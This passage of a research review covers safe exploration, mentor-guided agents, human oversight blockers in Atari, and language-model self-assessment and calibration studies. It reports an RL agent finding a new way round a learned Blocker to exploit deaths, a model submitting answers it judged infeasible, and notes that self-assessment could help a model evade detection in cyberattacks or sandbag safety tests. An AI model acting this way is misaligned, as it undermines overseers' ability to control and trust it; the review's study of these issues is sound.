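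The rest of the argument is that the risk compounds. Suppose a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε. After n attempts, the agent's probability of survival is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually stops having such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some means of destroying itself. They accept that the word wouldn't suit a chess program. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time, including a version of Thompson sampling.

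The theorem gives no timescale for any of this. It also requires the agent to take very strange environments seriously. As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never found out because he was sensible enough not to try. Bayes-optimal agents can also decline to test such possibilities, which is why they aren't asymptotically optimal. In one example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, one more trial would lower the expected value to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops trying for good, as the can-collecting robot did.

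In Cohen and colleagues' remedy, a mentor chooses the action whenever the agent, Mentee, explores. Otherwise, Mentee maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, its probability of deferring falls to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

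Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, Mentee is safe only when it explores. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still end up in a disaster while pursuing reward, if it generalised badly. The guarantee would still hold after the disaster, because it compares Mentee with a mentor in the same position.

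### When occasional questions are not enough

Can an agent with a mentor avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often? In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees an input x at each step and either acts or asks, in which case the mentor shows what to do. The agent never observes how risky its actions were. To let it reuse old answers, the model assumes what they call local generalization:

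|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Here μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a, and m(x) is the mentor's action. Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation therefore adds at most a small risk, and L limits how quickly that risk grows as the situations become less similar.

Even with this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

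The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into f equal sections and tosses a coin in each to decide which of two actions is right. The wrong action carries no risk of catastrophe at the ends of a section and a risk of L/(2f) in the middle. The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With L = 1, 10,000 sections and a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions gets no answers in at least 90% of the sections, and there it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has at most a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

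The number of sections has to be well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would have at least a 60% chance of surviving even if it was wrong every time.

### Acting in familiar states and asking in unfamiliar ones

The mentor's policy in this example consists of thousands of unrelated coin tosses, so no agent could learn it without asking about nearly every section. Most useful policies have more of a pattern. One measure of this is the VC dimension of a class of policies. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The class of rules "brake above a certain speed", with one rule for each speed, has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule in it brakes at the slower of two speeds but not at the faster.

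Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region, both the regret and the rate of questions can fall to zero. The same holds for any sequence of inputs if the class meets a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and draw one according to the weights to propose an action.
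2. On randomly chosen steps, ask the mentor anyway and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Among the mentor's recorded answers, find the most similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If it is close enough, act. Otherwise ask.

Familiarity here depends on the action as well as the situation. If the proposed action is to drive through a junction, a similar junction where the mentor stopped doesn't make that action familiar.

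The weights limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the familiarity check limits the added risk of each such mistake to L times the permitted distance. For example, with L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, 20 mistakes add at most 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The algorithm uses a smaller distance for longer runs. Unlike SafeOpt, it doesn't need to know L, but a larger L means more risk for a run of a given length.

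The agent is pessimistic about unfamiliar situations and treats an action as dangerous until it has evidence from a similar situation. Unlike the timid mice, an agent with a mentor can get that evidence by asking.

### Irreversible dynamics

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs, and avoiding catastrophe is the only aim. The 2025 paper covers agents that must also earn reward in a world where their actions determine which states they reach. The agent gets no resets and may never see the same state twice. Regret now compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start, so if the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven, the regret includes the full difference between them.

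The algorithm keeps the same rule of acting in familiar states and asking elsewhere. The proof splits the regret into two parts: the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and the loss from reaching worse states. To control the second part, Plaut and colleagues extend local generalization to the dynamics. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. Since a single wrong turn can cost all later reward, the bound contains a factor of about T:

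regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × regret in avoiding catastrophe.

The second regret in this bound is the sum of the extra risks of each step. If it is 0.02 over a million steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about 20,000 of a possible million points. As T grows, the second regret goes to zero, so the average loss per step does too.

The drawback is the number of questions. The bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks only as

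T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it takes 10⁸ steps to reach 1% when n = 1, and 10⁴⁴ steps when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of recorded data at the start could greatly reduce the need to ask.

The result also guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor. They report that Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Kosoy's result requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

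### Trial without Error

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human oversight on three Atari games. For about 4.5 hours, a human overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, on the recorded decisions, and it took over from the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

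Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose what would count as a catastrophe. In *Pong*, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in *Space Invaders*, shooting one's own barriers; and in *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent each one at the last moment without any skill at the game.

An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight there were none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. In *Road Runner* the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, which still amounts to about 100 deaths in a million frames. (*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes the method as able to train agents without a single catastrophe, which is true of only two of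 the three games.)

The *Road Runner* agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues think this position looked too different from the training examples for the Blocker to recognise the danger. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The Blocker had no rule for calling the overseer back when a situation looked new.

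A comparison agent that received large penalties for catastrophes, but was not blocked from causing them, never completely stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered *Pong*, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Attempts at catastrophic actions stopped only when the researchers switched off both further learning and the random choice of actions. They concluded that the network lost what it had learned about catastrophes once they became rare in its experience, so the Blocker had to stay on permanently.

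The overseer's working time is

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 110 days, so an overseer takes longer to train when the agent is safer. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate was at least a year. Saunders and colleagues suggested having agents seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them, or calling the overseer only near danger and in unfamiliar places.

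Later work on robots has taken up the second idea. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems, including ThriftyDAgger, which uses novelty and risk to decide on interventions, and RLIF, which treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. Most still leave a person to watch the robot and decide when to step in. UniIntervene++ uses a second learned agent to choose when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, and keeps human takeover as a last resort.

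### What asking for help requires

The agent needs a competent mentor, because the guarantees are all relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, an agent that copies it perfectly has no regret but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. In a long enough run, both are almost certain to fail, so the regret is close to zero. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

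It also matters whether the mentor demonstrates actions or vetoes them. Cohen and colleagues prefer a veto where the mentor can recognise danger, because it interrupts the agent less. But in complex environments, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and may miss the danger when an agent proposes it. If the agent instead lets the mentor choose the action, the mentor doesn't need to recognise the danger to avoid it.

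The second requirement is a sound measure of familiarity. The theory assumes that the agent can compute exact distances between situations, and that nearby situations carry similar risks. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, an agent that judged familiarity by size alone would wrongly treat the larger spot as familiar after seeing the smaller one.

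Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports a test by Czempin and colleagues (2026) of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, using the video game *CoinRun*. An agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask a mentor to play the rest of the level. Two established kinds of novelty detector, one of which relies on disagreement among several networks, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability worked better, and so did asking with a fixed probability at every step. Asking at random throughout the level works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing and so gets more chances to ask. It would be much less useful if reaching the wrong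 goal did immediate harm. Plaut suspects that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors normally have to find. Although the test covers only one game, it is direct evidence against assuming that agents can detect unfamiliar situations.

Asking for help also takes time. The overseer in *Pong* needed 0.8 seconds per frame, and a car on a motorway travels about 24 metres in that time. Plaut proposes that an agent should do nothing, or follow a fallback policy, until help arrives. Doing nothing is rarely safe at motorway speed, so the car would still need a fallback policy that works in unfamiliar conditions. The number of questions also grows with the number of agents. If 1,000 agents each make one decision a second and ask for help with 1% of them, their mentors receive ten questions a second.

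An agent without a mentor can decline to act. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told 12 language models when to quit a risky task. Across 144 simulated tasks with software tools, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The study did not test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may have come from the call for caution rather than the option to quit.

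Liaw and Plaut (2026) give a theoretical version, in which abstaining always earns 0 and acting may earn much less. Their agent acts only within a set distance of familiar situations, with a larger distance for longer runs, and stops acting in any region where the results turn out badly. They prove that its average regret per step goes to zero if rewards change gradually with distance. But they assume that the agent's actions don't affect which situations it meets next, so no action can trap it the way one can in Heaven or Hell.

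## Measuring whether risk-taking matches ability

An agent that asks for help or declines a task relies on its own judgement of what it can do. Its failure rate is a poor measure of that judgement, because a skilled agent that takes on hard tasks may fail as often as an unskilled one that takes on easy tasks. Psychologists who study how infants learn to move avoid this problem by first measuring the limit of each infant's ability, then recording which risks the infant takes on either side of it.

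### Infants at the edge

Researchers place an infant at the top of a ramp that adjusts from 0 to 50 degrees in 2-degree steps, and an experimenter stays alongside to catch the infant. The steepest slope that the infant can crawl or walk down marks the boundary between safe and risky, so the same slope may be safe for one infant and risky for another. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) applied this method to a sheer drop-off that adjusts from 0 to 90 cm. An older and more famous test, the visual cliff, used a single apparent drop of 30 cm under safety glass. The largest drop that 12-month-old crawlers can manage varies from 6 to 23 cm, so a single height can't show whether an infant's choice fits its ability.

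To find each infant's limit, the experimenters raised the drop by 3 cm after a success and lowered it by 2 cm after two unsuccessful trials. The limit was the largest drop that the infant managed at least two times out of three, while failing at least two times out of three at drops 1, 2 and 3 cm higher. Finding it took 44 trials on average. The infant then faced drops of 1 cm and 90 cm, a drop at its limit, and drops 6 cm below and above it. Its mother encouraged it in one set of trials and discouraged it in another.

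| Group | Infants | Experience in that posture | Average limit | Attempts 6 cm beyond the limit, when encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers, 12 months old | 11 | 4.3 months | 12 cm | rare |
| New walkers, 12 months old | 10 | 1.4 months | 5 cm | 55% |
| Experienced walkers, 18 months old | 9 | 5.4 months | 16 cm | rare |

When their mothers discouraged them, the new walkers still attempted the drop 6 cm beyond their limit on 64% of trials. They tried to walk over the 90-cm drop, which was taller than they were, on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 30% when their mothers discouraged them. Six of the ten tried it at least once.

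The new walkers were as old as the crawlers and had been crawling for about as long. Whatever they had learned about edges while crawling did not carry over to walking. Across all three groups, infants with more experience in their current posture made fewer attempts beyond their limit, even after the researchers controlled for age. Older walkers also sat or backed over the edge on many trials, while the new walkers seldom did anything except walk or stay put.

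Experienced infants can also revise their estimates when their ability changes. In the slope studies that Karasik and colleagues summarise, 18-month-olds normally followed their mothers' advice only on slopes at the limit of their ability. In slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they followed it even on slopes of 0 to 15 degrees.

The measured limit depends on willingness to try as well as ability. Karasik and colleagues count a refusal as an unsuccessful trial, so an infant who refuses drops it could manage gets a lower limit, and its caution then appears to match its ability. The method is therefore better at detecting recklessness than excessive caution.

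### Stairs, gaps and traffic

Adults are good at judging some of their own physical limits. *Affordance Realization in Climbing* (Seifert, Orth and colleagues, 2018) cites a classic study by Warren, in which young adults of different sizes judged a stair too high to climb normally once it exceeded 88% of their leg length. For someone with 80-cm legs, that is about 70 cm. People can also update such judgements without trying the action itself. In another experiment it describes, participants wore wooden blocks under their feet, which changed how high a seat they could use. Those who leaned against a wall between trials did not adjust their judgements, but those who stood freely or walked did, apparently because small, harmless movements gave them the information they needed.

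Children judge their own abilities less accurately than adults do. According to the review in *Mind the Gap* (Creem-Regehr, Gill and colleagues, 2019), children aged six to eight overestimated how far they could reach or step even when the task was well beyond their ability, whereas adults did so only when it was just beyond theirs. In simulated traffic, 10- and 12-year-olds on bicycles chose gaps as wide as adults did but left themselves less time to get across, so the same gaps were riskier for them. In a later study of crossing on foot, 12-year-olds also timed their crossings worse than adults but made up for it by waiting for wider gaps.

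Creem-Regehr and colleagues found that danger can change how people judge their ability. They gave 12 children, 13 teenagers and 12 young adults a virtual-reality headset and asked which gaps they could step across, first at ground level and then on a platform 15 metres up. All three age groups judged that the gaps they could cross were smaller at the greater height, although their physical ability was the same. Participants may have doubted their ability or wanted a larger safety margin, and the order of the two conditions may also have affected their answers. In the headset, children's estimates were more cautious than adults' relative to what they could really cross, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with real gaps.

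### Three causes of a bad gamble

An agent can take a bad gamble because its estimate of its success rate is too high overall. It can also do so because it can't tell the tasks it can do from those it can't, or because it likes risk. Excessive caution has the matching causes: estimates that are too low, poor discrimination, or risk aversion. To separate them, researchers usually ask the agent for a probability of success on each task and compare these with the outcomes. If p̂ᵢ is the prediction for task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over N tasks

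overconfidence = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)².

Expected calibration error is computed by grouping similar predictions, taking the absolute difference between the average prediction and the success rate in each group, and averaging these differences, weighting each by group size. For all three measures, zero is the best score.

A different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

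Suppose an agent can do five out of ten tasks. These are the scores for three possible sets of predictions:

| Prediction for the five it can do | Prediction for the five it can't | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so two agents with different faults can get the same score. For example, two agents might each succeed at half of their tasks. One predicts a 90% chance of success on the tasks it completes and 70% on those it fails, so it discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. The other predicts 50% on every task, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between tasks. Both have a Brier score of 0.25.

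Suppose an agent earns $1 for each task it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. A risk-neutral agent accepts any task it predicts has more than a 50% chance of success, so the agent with perfect discrimination accepts all ten and makes nothing. If it lowered every prediction by 30 percentage points, it would accept only the five tasks it can complete and earn $5. The same correction would gain nothing for the agent that predicts 80% throughout, because it can't distinguish the tasks it should decline.

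Risk aversion can hide overconfidence. If losing a dollar matters four times as much to the agent as gaining one, it accepts a task only when it estimates a chance of success above 80%. The agent with perfect discrimination then accepts the right five tasks even though its estimates are still wrong. But the same risk aversion would make a well-calibrated agent decline a task with a 75% chance of success, which is worth 50 cents on average.

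A refusal alone could come from either doubt or dislike of risk, as the jumping robot showed. The prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) therefore ask for a probability and a decision in the same answer. They also present the gamble in different ways, such as a bookmaker's bet or a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the result.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

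In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether language models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families could predict their own success. They began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, they asked the model how likely it was to write a correct solution in one attempt, and separately had it write the solution. They switched off hidden reasoning where a model had it, because the model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction.

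Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt included a warning that failure could be very costly. Most models did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at telling these tasks apart, as measured by AUROC, though most of them were worse at this than several GPT and Llama models. Within the GPT and Llama families, more capable models were not clearly better on either measure.

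### Nine contracts

In the next experiment, the models received a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result, which stayed in its context for later decisions. It received no feedback on contracts it declined.

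The design made every contract an even gamble in advance. Barkan and colleagues found 271 tasks that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed. They listed all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine successes and failures, then filled each position with a random task from the matching set. For GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that no longer fitted either set. Accepting or declining every contract gives an average profit of zero. A model with perfect foresight would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

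The models differed greatly in what they learned:

- GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero.
- Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and its acceptance rate a great deal. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve.
- The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable, with at most slight gains in AUROC.
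- Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse at discriminating as they went along.

All the models still gave average success estimates above 50% at the end, even though half of the tasks were ones they would fail.

A model can earn more without discriminating better because its profit depends on where it draws the line. With equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable tasks, the average profit per offer is

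½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted) − ½ × (share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

In a hypothetical example, a model with an AUROC of about 0.7 accepts 99% of the solvable tasks and 94% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 2.5 cents per offer. If it keeps the same ranking of tasks but raises its threshold until it accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents. That is about the most this ranking allows, so earning more would require better discrimination between solvable and unsolvable tasks.

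Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time, and looked in each group for the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p, a rational agent with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

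p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value it places on each level of wealth. Working through the levels one at a time gives the whole function. For example, a threshold of 80% at zero wealth implies that losing the next dollar matters four times as much as gaining it. Every model's function rose with wealth, as a rational agent's should, and showed risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the inflated estimates made them bad.

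This is a fairly weak test of rationality. A model that accepts 98% of its contracts will match a rule with a very low acceptance threshold at least 98% of the time, even if it ignores its estimates. The prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, which may account for some of the apparent risk aversion. A model would also look risk-averse if it based its choices on lower probabilities than the ones it reported, much as pessimism and risk aversion were hard to separate in the mice.

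The choice of tasks also affects what a test measures. Barkan and colleagues left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, so a model could do well on the remaining tasks by recognising what is hard for language models in general, without knowing its own particular strengths.

### Predictions during a long task

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten model versions on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that an agent fixes by editing files and running commands. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call it estimated its chance of completing the task successfully, and it made a final estimate after submitting its work.

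For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the agents got to know each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. It later fell below its starting value as their confidence on the second group kept growing and caught up. Several Sonnet models regained some ability to distinguish the two groups when they reviewed their finished work.

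GPT 4o, the weakest model in the test, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. It was also one of four versions whose final estimates discriminated significantly better than their first ones, along with GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning. Unlike the other OpenAI models, GPT 5.1 with reasoning did not improve steadily. Reasoning models as a group did no better than the rest.

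### Newer models

The overconfidence persists in newer models. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. One copy of a model did the repair and another estimated its chance of success. The second copy could read the files but not run any code. It made its estimate before the attempt, after seeing the finished repair, or after an instruction to search the repair for bugs. The cells below give overconfidence followed by AUROC:

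| Model | Actual success rate | Before the attempt | After it | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.39, 0.58 | 0.26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.77, 0.53 | 0.55, 0.51 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.37, 0.64 | 0.34, 0.55 | 0.20, 0.64 |

Seeing the finished repair didn't help the models tell good repairs from bad ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex's best Brier score was 0.31, while predicting its actual success rate of 35% for every task would have scored better, at 0.23. The same kind of rule would also have beaten the other two models.

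The search for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount on good and bad repairs, and a simple statistical rescaling of the ordinary estimates improved calibration far more than the search did. It lowered the other two models' estimates more on bad repairs, which suggests that it helped their estimates separate good repairs from bad ones, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

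Kaddour and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success partway through a task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so it had become pessimistic about good and bad attempts alike. Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise in the Sonnet models, but the two studies used different tasks and procedures, so it is hard to know why their results differ. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found high confidence midway through long tasks, with an average estimate of 77% against a success rate of 31%.

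*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones. A model that always predicts a 70% chance of success would show this pattern. It would be overconfident by 40 points on a test where it succeeds 30% of the time, and underconfident by 20 points on one where it succeeds 90% of the time. Gemini's lower success rate may therefore explain part of its greater overconfidence.

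Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may be more informative. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models also rated other aspects of each task, such as how much effort it would take. Using the most informative rating for each type of task raised AUROC by an average of 4.6 percentage points over confidence alone.

### Knowing without acting on it

Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes at one dollar throughout, so they couldn't test whether models become more selective when failure costs more. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. If a right answer earns 1 and declining earns 0, an agent that is indifferent to risk should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds

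penalty / (1 + penalty),

which is 50% at a penalty of 1 and 99% at a penalty of 100. On a set of very hard questions, the models declined about as often at high penalties as at low ones. A simple external rule, applied to the models' own confidence figures, would have avoided much of the resulting loss. This counts against a general claim that language models act rationally on their estimates. The decisions in the contract experiment may have fitted a threshold only because the threshold never had to move.

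*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adapted a design from experiments in which a rat judges an odour and then decides whether to wait for a reward. The model answers a question, reports its confidence, and later chooses whether to give a user the answer or say it doesn't know. Reported confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A close match between confidence and choice, like the one Barkan and colleagues found, is therefore no evidence that the confidence reflects ability.

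An agent may also recognise its limits and carry on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask a person for help, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it couldn't complete a task but submitted an answer anyway. It was the only model tested that explicitly called a task infeasible and still submitted an answer.

### Training a model to solve or delegate

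Since prompts alone haven't produced reliable self-assessment, several groups have trained models for it. Self-aware reinforcement learning, described earlier, rewards a model for predicting its success rate. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose, before answering, whether to solve a question itself or delegate it to a stronger model.

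Yang and colleagues first let the untrained model attempt each question five times. A mathematics question counts as solvable if at least one attempt is right. A multiple-choice science question needs at least three right attempts, because guessing can produce a right answer. During reinforcement learning, the model writes a short rationale and decides whether to solve the question. It earns +1 if the decision agrees with the solvability label and −1 if it doesn't. Because the untrained models chose to solve nearly everything, training began with questions on which the model's decisions varied.

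The training can change the ability that the model is supposed to assess. A model that learns to delegate hard mathematics and forgets how to do easy mathematics in the process should then delegate that too. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each model's ability again after training and judged its decisions against the new results. They measured the quality of the decisions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to "solve" and "delegate" and is at most 0.5 for a model that never delegates. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the results were:

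| Training | Macro F1, mathematics | Ability kept | Macro F1, science | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Imitating the labels | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Imitating a stronger model's reasons and the labels | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Across six models, reinforcement learning preserved essentially all of the models' original ability and usually led to the best decisions. Its advantage was clearer in mathematics than in science, where imitation sometimes did as well or better.

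The models could have learned which questions are hard in general instead of which ones are hard for them. To check, Yang and colleagues took models trained on mathematics or science and gave them 722 programming problems. They compared each model's decisions with its own success rates and with those of OLMoE, an unrelated model. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, the decisions still correlated with the model's own success at 0.22 to 0.32. With the model's own success rate held constant, the correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. The models had therefore learned something about their own abilities, though the correlations are modest and the comparison involves only one other model.

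Delegation also improved accuracy on mathematics questions. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% correctly, and a much larger model answered 86%. When Qwen3-4B selected which questions to pass to the larger model, the two together answered 80% correctly, compared with 72% when the same number of questions were passed on at random.

The labels suit settings where failure does little harm. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a mathematics question on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, about 67%, so the training would usually reward it for taking on the question. Where failures do harm, the label should depend on success in a single attempt and on how much harm a failure would do. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that rewards single-attempt accuracy and penalizes delegating.

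Getting better at a task doesn't by itself teach a model when to delegate. *EdgeWise* (2026) trains a small model to hand over individual steps of long tasks. It compares this model with a control that improved its skill through ordinary reinforcement learning and learned how to delegate, but not when. The control did worse than the model trained specifically in when to delegate.

Even successful training may give agents only limited foresight. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on the outcomes of their own attempts. This raised the AUROC of their confidence, measured after they chose a first action but before they saw any result, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among attempts at the same task, however, these first estimates were no better than chance. The agents had learned which tasks they tended to fail, but they couldn't tell whether a particular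 first action would lead to failure, which an action filter would need to do.

### What the tests leave out

When the model fails in these experiments, it loses a point or an imaginary dollar, and nobody else loses anything. Suppose instead that a contract pays the agent $1 for success and costs it $1 for failure, but a failure also does $10 of damage to someone else. An agent that accurately estimates its chance of success at 80% expects to gain 60 cents by accepting, while the other person expects to lose $2. If the agent counted that damage as its own, it would accept only when its chance of success was above 11/12, or about 92%. Calibration and AUROC would be the same whichever threshold the agent used, so they can't show whether it takes account of harm to others.

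The next contract also arrives whatever happened in the last one. If a single failure ended the series, the agent would also be risking its future earnings, like the jumping robot facing a fatal fall. Let V be the expected value of the remaining contracts. Accepting is then worthwhile only if

p > (1 + V) / (2 + V).

If V is $4, the agent needs a probability of success above 83% instead of 50%. An agent that behaved sensibly in the experiment could therefore take far too much risk where failure is final.

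The experiments also don't show whether the models valued what they could learn from a trial. Barkan and colleagues didn't test whether the models were more willing to take on doubtful contracts when more contracts remained.

Better self-assessment can also help a model do harm. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model carrying out a cyberattack could avoid detection by attempting only what it can do. A model that deliberately underperforms on a safety test also has to know which questions it can answer, and an overconfident one would score lower than it intended.

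Finally, a test on 100 or even 1,000 tasks can't measure the small probabilities that matter when a mistake is irreversible. If an agent completes 100 tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps requires a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. To show that at the same confidence, the agent would have to complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure.

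## How language-model agents explore, and what it does to learning and harm

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which a program turns into a click on a web page, a command or a call to a software tool. Purely random text is almost useless for exploration because it is rarely a valid command. In training, the agent usually explores by attempting the same task several times, picking each word at random according to the probability the model assigns it, much as in Boltzmann exploration. It may therefore never try an action to which the model assigns a very low probability.

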